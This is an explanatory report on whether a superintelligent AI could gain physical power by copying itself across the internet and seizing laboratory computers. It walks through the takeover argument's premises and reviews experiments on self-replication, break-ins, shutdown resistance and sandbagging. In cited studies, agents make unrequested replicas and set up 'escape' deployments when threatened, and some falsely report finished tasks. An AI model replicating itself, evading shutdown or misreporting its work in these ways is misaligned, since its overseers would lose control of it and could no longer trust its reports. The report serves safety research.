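# Can a superintelligent AI take control of advanced laboratories by copying itself across the internet and seizing their computers?

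## What an AI needs in order to run, and what a laboratory's computers do

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain the power to override human decisions. In one version, an AI that starts with only an internet connection copies itself onto other people's computers, breaks into the networks of advanced laboratories, and uses the machines there to gain physical power, meaning the ability to make and move things on a large scale without people's consent. Several of the argument's seven premises depend on facts about computers, such as how large an AI model is, what hardware it needs, and which machines in a laboratory can move objects.

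The AI in the argument is superintelligent, meaning that it far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, including programming, science, planning, persuasion and strategy. No developer has shown such a system, and the strongest models of December 2026 fall short of the definition because their abilities are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts using evidence published before December 2025, described the abilities of the systems it reviewed as "jagged". Those systems could answer graduate-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks. Models have improved a good deal since then, so some of those examples are probably out of date.

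Every experiment so far has therefore tested an AI weaker than the one in the argument, so the results are only indirect evidence. A superintelligent AI could presumably do anything an existing model can do, but an existing model's failure may reflect only that model's limits. Some obstacles, such as the memory on a chip or the hours a chemical reaction takes, depend much less on how clever the software is, so evidence about them applies more directly to a superintelligent AI.

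In this report, a "laboratory" is a place where people do physical experiments, not a company that builds AI models, which journalists also call an "AI lab". The advanced laboratories in the argument work in biology, chemistry, materials science and nanotechnology (building structures a few billionths of a metre across). Their equipment makes or alters organisms, molecules, materials and these tiny structures, and software controls some of it.

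### Weights and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the model makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training, which uses the most computation, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces a very long list of weights, and anyone who has that list and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

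The list is stored on disk as one or more files, whose total size is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six freely downloadable models, lists 2.2 gigabytes for a model with 0.9 billion weights and 758 gigabytes for one with 375 billion, or a little over two bytes per weight. The small model fits on a cheap memory stick, and the large one fills most of a one-terabyte drive.

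Engineers can shrink the file by storing each number less precisely. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba takes 51.8 gibibytes (a gibibyte is about 7% more than a gigabyte) in its standard form and 28.8 in a form that gives most weights one byte instead of two. Kimi K3, one of the largest models that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion weights according to the chip maker NVIDIA. The forum post *I researched the practical GPU specs for Kimi-K3* puts the download at about 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per weight.

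Inference means running a trained model to produce output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for OpenAI's language models. Software first turns the input text, called the prompt, into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for an entry in a fixed vocabulary. The model takes in these tokens and produces new ones, one after another, which the software turns back into text. Each model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that it can handle in one inference call.

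All of this takes computing power, or compute, which for large models comes mainly from accelerators, chips that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Producing a single answer takes far less compute than training the model did. But answers now take more compute than they used to, because developers train models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and each extra token requires more calculation.

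### From a model to an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out. It can write a command but has no means of carrying one out. The harness supplies the means. This is the software around the model that runs its commands, gives it tools, keeps its notes and decides what goes into the limited context window. (Some writers call it scaffolding.)

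Bolin's account of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, shows how the harness and the model work together. The harness sends the model a task and a list of the available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls. When the conversation has nearly filled the context window, the harness replaces it with a shorter version and continues.

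A model joined to a harness in this way is an agent. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans, adapts over many uncertain steps, and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight.

The parts of an agent can run on different computers. OpenAI's *Architecture* describes a set-up in which the harness runs on OpenAI's machines while the commands run elsewhere, perhaps on the customer's laptop. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* divides the agent further. The "brain" is Anthropic's model, Claude, with its harness, the "hands" are the tools and the machines on which commands run, and a separate log records everything that has happened. One brain can control many hands, and if the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and continue from the last entry.

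So an agent can act on a computer without its model running there. If an AI company's agent is running commands on a laboratory's machine, the weights may never have left the company's data centre, and the company can stop the agent by shutting the model down there. To keep going after that, the AI would need a harness and another copy of its weights running elsewhere. It would also need the log if the new copy is to continue where the old one stopped. A harness is easy to obtain. OpenAI publishes the code of its Codex harness, and Bolin notes that it works with any model service that accepts requests in the same format.

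### Where a model can run

A model's weights are a file that can be copied exactly, and running the model is arithmetic, so the same weights and software make the same model on any suitable computers, not only the ones that produced the weights. The computers need enough memory to hold the weights and chips fast enough to do the arithmetic.

Memory matters because inference uses the weights repeatedly. In the simplest designs, every weight is used to produce every token. Kimi K3 instead divides its weights into 896 blocks called experts and uses only 16 of them for any one token, so about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights are active at a time. This greatly reduces calculation but not memory use, because the next token may need a different 16 and all the blocks have to stay quickly accessible. No single accelerator holds 1.56 terabytes, so the hardware post on Kimi K3 discusses groups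 of them, beginning with eight of NVIDIA's top-end B300 chips.

Some small models, by contrast, can run on a phone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions farmers in East Africa who use such a model offline to diagnose diseased cassava leaves.

An AI can't run usefully if any of the three things is missing. An office computer might have enough disk space for a 758-gigabyte file but far too little memory to run the model at a practical speed. A rack of idle accelerators can't run a model until somebody loads the weights onto it.

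Of the three, the weights are the part that some developers keep private. Customers use a closed model by sending text to the developer's servers and getting text back, without receiving the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, and the developer cannot recall them afterwards. On the index of model ability that Mozilla reproduces for 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models were closed and the next four were open. The research group Epoch AI estimated that open models lag closed ones by about four months on average. Anyone with the hardware can therefore already run models somewhat weaker than the best, but to copy the strongest models, a person or an AI would first have to get the weights out of the developer's systems.

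### Worms

Programs that copy themselves across networks are much older than language models. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without a person's help and, unlike a virus, doesn't need to attach itself to other software, as the FBI's account, *The Morris Worm*, explains. The best-known early case began on 2 November 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released an experimental program from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It exploited a security flaw in one version of the Unix operating system and copied itself much faster than Morris had expected, often onto machines that already had it. Within hours it had reached an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. It destroyed no files, but the copies used so much capacity that the computers became extremely slow. Morris and a friend sent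 out instructions for removing it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. At the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, a computer scientist noticed the load on his machine jump a thousandfold within seconds, according to the laboratory's *The 1988 Morris worm, the internet’s first cyberattack*. The laboratory cut the links among its 825 unclassified computers and to the internet, and only six machines were infected. Students at Berkeley soon wrote a repair, but some other organisations stayed off the network for as long as a week.

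The Morris worm could run on the ordinary computers of its day, so each one it entered could immediately help spread it. A large AI model needs far more memory and processing power, so many of the computers it might reach could store some of its files or run commands for it but could not run the model itself.

### The computers in a laboratory

A modern laboratory has roughly three layers of computers. The top layer is made up of the office laptops, email accounts and shared folders that staff use to write papers, order supplies and read results. These are much like those in any other organisation.

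The middle layer is the software that schedules and records experiments. Most sizeable laboratories have electronic notebooks and a sample-tracking system. *UniLabOS* (2025), which presents an operating system for automated laboratories, describes these products as tools for compliance, tracking and archiving. They typically record what happened and cannot control a device. Laboratories with more automation also have scheduling software, which sets what each instrument does and when.

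The lowest-level computers in a laboratory are the controllers inside its instruments and robots. Engineers class these as operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The US standards agency's definition, NIST's *operational technology* (2016), covers any programmable device that directly senses or changes the physical world, so it also includes a building's ventilation controls and electronic door locks.

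*Materials Acceleration Platform for Electrochemistry* (Persaud, Werezak and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory system in which software connects the lower two layers. The system, which a Canadian government laboratory and the University of Toronto helped to build, tests how stainless steel corrodes. It is a self-driving lab, meaning that software chooses the next experiment and machines carry it out. A server receives a request over the network for a particular sample, solution and measurement. A scheduling program breaks the request into tasks (move the sample, fill the cell, measure, rinse) and assigns them to whichever of eight test cells is free. Small programs called drivers then translate each task into instructions for a particular pump, motor or meter.

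In one run, the software had 80 combinations of acidity and salt to explore. It began with four and chose 24 more by itself, each time selecting from where its predictions were least certain. People had already cut and polished the steel, mixed the stock solutions and filled the sample racks.

The layers work at different speeds, which is one reason for keeping them apart. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines, gives milliseconds for controlling a device, seconds for a step of an experiment, and minutes to hours for a scientific decision. A motor about to hit something cannot wait for a reply from a distant server. In *UniLabOS*, local computers therefore handle movement and the safety interlocks, which block or stop dangerous actions, while remote services do the scheduling. If the outside connection fails, the local computers keep running the jobs already in their queue.

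Many instruments also come with an ordinary PC that runs the manufacturer's software and sits between the scheduler and the device. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes such a setup for an instrument that separates and identifies the chemicals in a sample. The PC is separate from the laboratory's server and connects to it only through a single service, and the system keeps a list of approved methods. An AI agent on the server side can propose an experiment but cannot bypass the services that authorise it.

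Few laboratories are so orderly. *UniLabOS* describes laboratories with instruments from different makers and decades, connected by anything from old serial cables to modern network ports. New devices often need a custom driver. The paper attributes much of the slow spread of automation to this variety. In many laboratories, no software connects the record of an experiment to the equipment that performs it, so a person reads the plan on a screen and carries it out at the bench.

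## The argument from an internet connection to physical power

Different writers contributed parts of the takeover scenario between about 2006 and 2025, and most did not think the AI would have to seize a laboratory. Together, the parts form an argument with seven premises.

1. The AI would want more computing power and physical means than people have given it, and would take them without permission.
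2. It can copy itself to computers that its developers do not run.
3. It can seize enough computing power there to keep its abilities.
4. It can break into the computers of advanced laboratories.
5. Those computers direct enough of the laboratories' work that whoever controls the computers controls the work.
6. That work yields physical power.
7. People do not stop the AI in time.

If all seven premises are true, the AI gains physical power. If any is false, this route fails, though another might still work. In the first premise, an AI "wants" computing power if it keeps choosing actions that get it more, whether or not it feels anything.

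The second and third premises matter only once people notice what the AI is doing and try to switch it off. Until then, it could work on a laboratory's computers from its developer's data centre.

### How the scenario developed

The best-known early version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined a mind running a million times as fast as a human one, so that it could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Such a mind could do little in the physical world if it always had to wait for people to act for it. Yudkowsky expected it to look for the shortest path to "rapid infrastructure", his term for a means of changing the physical world quickly on a large scale. His main candidate was molecular nanotechnology, machines that build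 things molecule by molecule.

In the scenario he sketched, the AI uses laboratories only as suppliers. It designs some molecules, emails orders to companies that make such things for anyone who pays, and uses payment, blackmail or deception to get one person to combine the deliveries. The result is a crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) estimates that this would take roughly a week from when the AI can first design the molecules, and says he made the whole scenario up. The AI doesn't copy itself or break into anything. The plan's success depends on whether such a machine is possible and whether anyone catches on.

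Yudkowsky discusses seizing computers separately, in his blog post *Hard Takeoff* (December 2008). He considers an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It could speed up by renting many computers or by taking over poorly defended ones on the internet, which he calls "eating the Internet". With 10,000 times the computing power, it might improve only 10 times as fast, but each improvement would then apply to far more hardware and might lead to more improvements.

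The AI in the post takes over computers to think with, and the post doesn't mention laboratories. It also assumes that many scattered computers could run the AI. One commenter objected that such an AI would probably have little program code and would consist mostly of a vast set of learned numbers, as today's models do.

In *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, an internet forum post from June 2014 or earlier, MIRI asked readers for ways an AI could go "from being on an internet-connected computer to controlling substantial physical resources". It wanted suggestions that relied little on nanotechnology and that ordinary scientists would find plausible within about 15 years. One reader described an AI that spreads from computer to computer, using what it finds on each to enter more, until it can use them to think, suppress news of its existence and operate factory robots. Another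 suggested it could hack into laboratories and instruct "people or machines" there to make something deadly enough to blackmail the world.

Other readers were unimpressed. One called the request an invitation to tell scary stories, because it didn't specify the available technology, the AI's energy and computing needs, or its motives. Another brought up Stuxnet, the malicious program that reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Whoever sent it could wreck the centrifuges but could not have used them to build and launch a weapon.

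The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the most systematic treatment of the scenario. Bostrom listed six "superpowers", abilities in which an AI substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined. *Superintelligence 8*, the notes of an online reading group, lists them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI could use hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and to escape human control. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI first improves itself, then prepares in secret while pretending to be harmless, and acts openly only when it expects to win.

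Bostrom retold Yudkowsky's mail-order story as an illustration and warned readers not to dwell on its details. He listed automation in research labs among the trends that might help an AI, but he doubted that any of them would make a difference, because one cooperative person doing physical work for the AI would probably be enough for the secret phase. On that view, an AI wouldn't need to break into laboratories, although it could.

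In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs would not need to be superintelligent to defeat humanity if there were enough of them. Adapting figures from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ per second. The computers that trained it could then run copies for a total of 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. This calculation covers the developer's own computers, so an AI that had escaped would have to find hardware elsewhere.

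Karnofsky set motive aside and asked whether such a population could win if it tried. It would need a "headquarters", meaning property where nobody can shut it down, and he thought human allies might rent one for it. In a variant where people run very few AIs, a single AI hacks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits some people and earns money to buy more server space, all without seizing a laboratory.

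Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The middle of the book is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, which escapes its developer's control, acquires money and computing power, and relies on people to act for it until it has machines of its own. They present the story as one way things could go, not a forecast.

| Version | Premises it needs | How the AI gets things done in the physical world |
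|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 chapter | 1, 6, 7 | Orders from commercial laboratories and one human helper |
| *Hard Takeoff* | 1, 2, 3 | Not covered |
| Readers' seizure scenarios in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* | 1 to 7 | Hacked factories or laboratories |
| Bostrom | 1, 6, 7; hacking optional | A human accomplice, then its own machines |
| *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* | 2, 3, 7; assumes 1 | Human allies, rented property, robots |
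| Yudkowsky and Soares | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | Mostly people at first |

So the version in which the AI seizes laboratories is the most demanding of the six, and it comes from forum comments. The better-known authors mostly avoided the fourth and fifth premises by having humans help the AI in their scenarios.

### Why an AI might want more resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for the first premise in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot built to play chess. Its designers give it no goal of surviving or making money, but it can't win games while it is switched off, and more computing power would let it examine more moves. Omohundro argued that unless its designers took special care, a robot that chose its actions purely by their effect on its chess would resist being switched off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and gather resources with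 no regard for anyone's safety.

Bostrom turned this into two general claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake), so a very intelligent AI need not have goals that people would approve of. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that AIs with very different final goals will still pursue many of the same instrumental goals (goals pursued because they help achieve the final ones). Staying in operation, keeping its goals unchanged, becoming more capable and acquiring resources all help an AI achieve a very wide range of final goals, including harmless ones such as proving theorems.

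Both claims need care, because a superintelligent AI would not necessarily do everything it could. Yudkowsky's own chapter warns against this inference, which he calls the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy: concluding that the future will be full of city-sized cheesecakes because a superintelligent AI could bake them. The convergence argument is meant to show why an AI would seek resources in particular, since computing power, unlike giant cheesecakes, is useful for nearly everything.

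The usefulness of extra computers only partly explains why an AI would seize them, because the gain may not be worth the risk. An AI with the task of booking a flight by Friday within a fixed budget gains very little from an extra data centre and may lose everything if somebody catches it taking one. Even an AI with large ambitions might prefer to earn its resources. One reader who answered MIRI's request argued that an AI expecting people to destroy it on discovery would avoid quick, risky moves and build its position through legitimate business. Defenders of the premise can answer that a superintelligent AI would run much smaller risks than a clumsy one, and that even a modest task leaves some doubt about success, which more resources could reduce. The strength of that answer depends on how much the AI cares about raising its chance of success by the last fraction of a percent.

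Another objection is that the claim about "a wide range of final goals" concerns possible goals, and developers don't pick goals at random. They train models to follow instructions and respect limits. If that works well enough, it matters little that most other conceivable goals would favour theft. But nobody can yet read a model's goals directly from its weights, so developers judge training mainly by how the model behaves, and it may behave differently in situations that its training never covered.

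Copying also has a drawback that the simple version of Omohundro's chess robot story leaves out. Another reader of the MIRI thread said that, if they were an AI, they would not want to spread their code around the world, because people would alter it and produce rivals with slightly different goals, such as making a particular person rich. Someone else suggested that the AI could release only versions that are hard to modify, though it is unclear whether that would work. An AI could therefore want more resources without wanting many copies of itself.

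The first premise is therefore a prediction about how training will turn out, and an argument from definitions cannot settle it. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) also examines Omohundro's paper as a prediction, one of five, alongside those of the original Dartmouth conference on AI.

### Whether current models try to replicate

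Existing models offer some evidence on the first premise, which depends on whether a model copies itself without being told to rather than on whether it can. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, notes that even a perfect score on its replication tests would not mean that a model would try to copy itself spontaneously.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to replicate. This is somewhat reassuring, but the report covers only models released up to October 2025, and the models of late 2026 are much more capable. The strength of the finding also depends on how thoroughly the institute looked. To detect sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), the institute ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 records of past tests. It found no model reasoning openly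 about underperforming, though a few models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The report describes no similar search for attempts to replicate.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tried to provoke the behaviour in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. They gave 21 models the job of looking after an online service on a cluster, a group of computers that work together. The agent was part of the service and could start more copies of it, called replicas, with a single command, but nobody told it to. Each model had ten trials in each of two situations.

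In the first situation, demand surged and the agent had to bring the response time back below 50 milliseconds. Claude Sonnet 4, from Anthropic, succeeded in all ten trials and started 20 new replicas in total, or two per trial. Qwen-2.5-72b, from Alibaba, also succeeded in all ten, but it started 66 replicas and exceeded the necessary number every time. The success rate alone would not have distinguished the two models, so the researchers also measured the overuse rate, which is the share of trials in which a model made more replicas than the job required.

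They then added a contradictory instruction that forbade the agent to use the cluster's resources. This reduced the number of trials in which OpenAI's o4-mini started replicas from nine out of ten to two. When the researchers also threatened to shut it down if it failed, the number rose to three. They read this as a sign that models disregard limits when their survival is at stake, but one extra trial is weak evidence for that. They also write that the Claude models obeyed the ban perfectly. Their figures show this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Claude Sonnet 4 still started replicas in every trial.

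The second situation produced larger changes. An automated process kept closing replicas to free up resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. Claude Sonnet 4, which had never overused resources in the first situation, now did so in nine of ten trials and started 63 replicas. In four trials it set up a separate deployment of the service that the automated process couldn't reach, which Zhang and colleagues call an escape. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in seven trials. Llama 3.1 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, started no replicas.

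The paper's summary, that more than half of the models show a pronounced tendency toward "uncontrolled self-replication", sounds more alarming than these results are. The agents were managing the cluster at the researchers' request, and every "escape" stayed inside it. A human administrator might well restart a service that something kept closing. For the commercial models, the cluster had no accelerators and each model ran on its own company's servers, so a new replica of "Claude" contained the service's software but none of Claude's weights. The experiment does show that a model's restraint in a calm situation is weak evidence of what it will do when something threatens its task. This matters because the takeover argument concerns an AI that people may be about to switch off.

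It's less clear what will happen as models improve. An earlier report from the same laboratory, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), describes the same kind of test on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The smallest, with 7 billion weights, never made a replica. The 32-billion version succeeded in 40% of trials and the 72-billion version in all of them. But different developers' models behaved differently, and the report concludes that capability alone does not determine the risk.

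Both Shanghai studies also suggest that models are more restrained when they reason before acting, but the evidence is mixed. In the surge test, Alibaba's Qwen3-32b had an overuse rate of 80% with reasoning and 100% without. But in the closing-process test, the rate was 70% with reasoning and 40% without.

Zhang and colleagues cite two other studies from 2025 that bear on the premise. Yufei He and colleagues reported that models trained through reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm rewards successful attempts, may take up intermediate goals such as self-replication while working on something else. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reported models resisting shutdown. Both results resemble Omohundro's chess robot on a small scale, since copying itself or staying on is a means for the model to finish its work. None of these studies shows a model gathering computers for some lasting purpose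 of its own, which the takeover argument requires, but they make it harder to dismiss the first premise as pure speculation.

### How likely are all seven together?

An argument with seven premises can be weak even if each premise is fairly strong. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all seven are true is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. With 90% for each premise, the chance is about 48%, and with 50% it is less than 1%. For all seven to be more likely true than not, each would need a chance of about 91%. These percentages are illustrative, not estimates.

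Every detail added to a prediction makes the whole less probable, yet people often judge the more detailed version to be more likely because detail makes a story feel more real. Yudkowsky's 2006 draft includes this warning before the mail-order story.

The simplest defence of the argument is that its steps are correlated. An AI that has already copied itself past a developer's security team is probably very good at breaking into computers, so it should find the laboratories' computers easier to break into. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that the AI is so far ahead of its opponents that each step has a 98% chance of success, and a 50% chance that it isn't, in which case each step has a 62% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance on average, but the chance that all seven succeed is half of 0.98⁷ plus half of 0.62⁷, or about 0.45, which is more than twice the earlier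 figure.

The multiplication rule is correct. The mistake is estimating each step's chance of success without assuming that the AI has completed the earlier ones. If the steps always succeed or fail together, the chance that all of them succeed is 80%, the same as for each step.

The premises can also be negatively correlated. Success at the third could make the seventh less likely, because the more computers the AI seizes, the more owners may notice. A more capable AI does not make every premise more likely. The fifth depends largely on how people have built their laboratories. If a technician has to carry each sample from one machine to the next, better software does not by itself remove the need for the technician, though the AI might persuade or hire one.

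The appeal to correlation rests on the assumption that enough intelligence makes nearly everything easier. Yudkowsky compares this to playing chess against a much stronger player, where you can't predict the moves but can predict who will win. The comparison holds if the outcome depends mainly on skill, as it does in chess, where both sides start with equal pieces. An AI with an internet connection starts with almost no physical power, and people disagree about how far skill can make up for that.

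*Superintelligence 8* quotes a related objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligent AI might compare to people as an elephant does to a mouse, rather than as a person does to a mouse. A member of the reading group took a middle position, arguing that humans 20,000 years ago had roughly modern brains but little power, and that most of what people can do today comes from knowledge and tools built up over generations. An AI could start with much of that knowledge, but it would not start with the tools.

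Another reply, made in Yudkowsky's draft, is that an AI blocked on one path will choose another. If a laboratory's computers turn out to be well defended, it might try a different laboratory, rent a machine or pay someone to do the work. Alternatives can raise the odds a great deal, but almost every route still needs the AI to want resources and people to fail to stop it. At 80% each, those two conditions together have a 64% chance, and all five premises together have a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the AI has four independent routes, each with that same 33% chance, at least one works about 80% of the time, and also requiring the two shared conditions brings the total to roughly 51%. The total can never exceed 64%, however many routes there are.

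This reply supports a broader claim than the one about laboratories. Each extra route makes it more likely that an AI gains physical power somehow, but is also a reason to doubt that the AI would seize laboratories. Evidence that laboratories are hard to enter or hard to run remotely would count heavily against this scenario, but much less against Yudkowsky's original one, in which the AI only has to place an order.

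## Whether an AI can copy itself to other computers

The second premise of the takeover argument is that an AI can copy itself to computers its developers do not run. Several groups tested existing models on this in 2025 and 2026, and most reported some success, but they did not all count the same thing as a copy. In some of the best-known results, the AI installed a different model rather than itself, or directed the spread from a server it never left.

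### What counts as self-replication

Self-replication means that an AI sets up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) define it by four conditions in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. The AI has to work out the steps and carry them out by itself. The copy has to be running and able to take instructions, so a file of weights on a disk does not count. The copy also has to keep running if someone switches off the original. Finally, it has to have the same abilities as the original, including the ability to make more copies.

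A full copy needs a harness as well as the weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) also counts the prompt as part of a full copy, because a copy without instructions would do nothing until it received some.

The difficulty of copying depends partly on what access the AI starts with. In the easiest version, people have already given it access to the second computer, and it only has to move the files and get the model running. In a harder version, it has to break into the second computer first. Chain replication is harder still, because the new copy must then copy itself to a third computer. A single copy in a safe place would be enough for an AI to survive its developer's attempt to switch it off, so the second premise doesn't strictly require a chain. But a chain would make it much easier to satisfy the third premise, about seizing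 enough computing power.

### Surrogates, successors and remote weights

Suppose Claude breaks into a server and installs Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, with a prompt telling it to carry on. Qwen is then a surrogate copy. This is not self-replication by the standard of Pan and colleagues, because Qwen lacks Claude's abilities. Qwen might also lack Claude's aims, except for any the prompt conveys. If Anthropic then shut Claude down, only the weaker model would remain. The experiment would still be evidence about whether Claude could copy itself, because installing another model's weights takes much the same work as installing one's own. However, an AI may be unable to access its own weights, or they may be too large for the new computer.

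A distilled successor, meaning a smaller model trained to imitate the output of a larger one, is harder to classify. It has new weights, so it is not a copy in the way a duplicated file is, but it may do many of the same things. Air and colleagues mention distillation as one way a capable AI could run on cheaper hardware, though they did not test it. If equal ability is the condition that matters, whether the successor counts as a copy is a matter of degree. One that could do everything the original did, including making its own successors, would support the takeover argument as well as an exact copy, but one that could hold a conversation and not manage a long task would not. The AI would also have to find computing power for the training, and it would risk creating a rival with slightly different goals.

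In the remaining hard case, the agent spreads but its weights stay in the developer's data centre. The forum post *Personality self-replicators* discusses agents built with frameworks such as OpenClaw, whose character and instructions are stored in small text files that together take up about 50 kilobytes. Such an agent could copy the files to another computer and start a second agent there, which would call the same model over the internet. This is much easier than moving the weights, which may be millions of times larger, but it leaves every copy dependent on one supplier. Pan and colleagues left out models that people can reach only through a company's service because, if OpenAI switched off its server, the original and the copy would both stop.

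The developer has no such switch if the AI has put its weights on a large seized computer. Small computers that send queries to that computer are then useful additions. The second premise therefore requires at least one running set of weights outside the developer's control, but not weights on every machine.

An agent can also download its own weights from a public website instead of sending them from its current computer. Some agents in the study by Air and colleagues did this without the researchers suggesting it. This meets the definition because the new copy is the same model and keeps running without the original. Only an open-weight model can do this.

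### Copying with access already given

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the easiest case, in which the model can already use the target environment. They connected 32 language models, with 1.6 billion to 123 billion weights, to a simple harness and asked each to replicate itself onto the target. This was an isolated environment on a physical server, with only basic software installed. Each model had ten trials, and a trial succeeded if the copied model and its harness were both running and answering requests.

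Eleven of the 32 models succeeded. The smallest of these had about 14 billion weights, few enough to run on a personal computer. Larger models succeeded more often, from one in ten trials at 14 billion weights to seven in ten at 123 billion. Success was also linked to general ability, and every model that succeeded averaged more than 39 points on LiveBench, a public test of reasoning, language and other skills.

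The team also tried three harder situations and saw at least some successes in each. In one, the target lacked software, disk space or full network access. In another, the AI had instructions to avoid being shut down. In the third, the AI was working on something unrelated when it came across signs that people meant to shut it down, and it copied itself without being told to. This last result is relevant to the first premise, about what an AI would want, and resembles the behaviour that Zhang and colleagues saw when an automated process kept closing an agent's replicas.

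*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a forum post about an earlier paper by the same team, accepts that the agents could copy both their weights and their harness, and could adapt when something went wrong. It says the team had plausibly shown AI crossing a line that many experts wanted it never to cross, but that the agents did not technically reach the threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation" set by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

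The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, examines the gap between copying files to a computer that someone has provided and surviving on the open internet. The institute listed four abilities that an AI would need: obtaining its weights, installing itself on new computers, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping its access for a long time while evading control. It then wrote 20 families of tasks covering these abilities and scored each family separately. One family directly tests chain replication, in which an agent sets up copies across a network and a copy then does the same.

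Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the seven models the institute tested. It scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when only the hardest variants counted. The scoring is generous because it measures the chance of at least one success in ten tries, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of single tries scores about 52% (1 − 0.93¹⁰). The models were good at using cloud companies' websites and handling payments. They failed to get past identity checks, and they had trouble extracting weights protected by realistic defences and setting up copies that would keep running.

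The institute concluded from this design that a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but a model that can do each task separately may still fail to do them in sequence. Some scores also understated ability, because a few models claimed to have finished without doing anything, and others noticed that the setting was simulated and declined to continue. These results are now old. According to Air and colleagues, the institute later measured a rise in replication ability from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

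### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, published the fullest study of the harder version, in which the AI has to break into a computer before copying anything to it. They ran more than 1,000 experiments.

A typical run used two isolated environments on a server with accelerators. One held the agent, and the other held a small web application that the researchers had written with a single deliberate security flaw. They gave the agent the application's address, told it to break in and install a complete copy of the model and its harness, and gave it no further help. The researchers recorded four milestones for the break-in and four for the copying, and counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered a request.

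The open-weight models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models could not because their weights were on their companies' servers. The researchers instead gave them the files of Qwen3.5-122B, a model with 122 billion weights, to install. Every success by a Claude or GPT model in this study therefore produced a copy of Qwen3.5-122B.

| Model | Runs it did not refuse | Gained full control of the target | Left a working copy | Weights it installed |
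|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) | Qwen's |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) | Qwen's |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) | Qwen's |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) | Its own |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 9 | 0 | None |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) | Its own |
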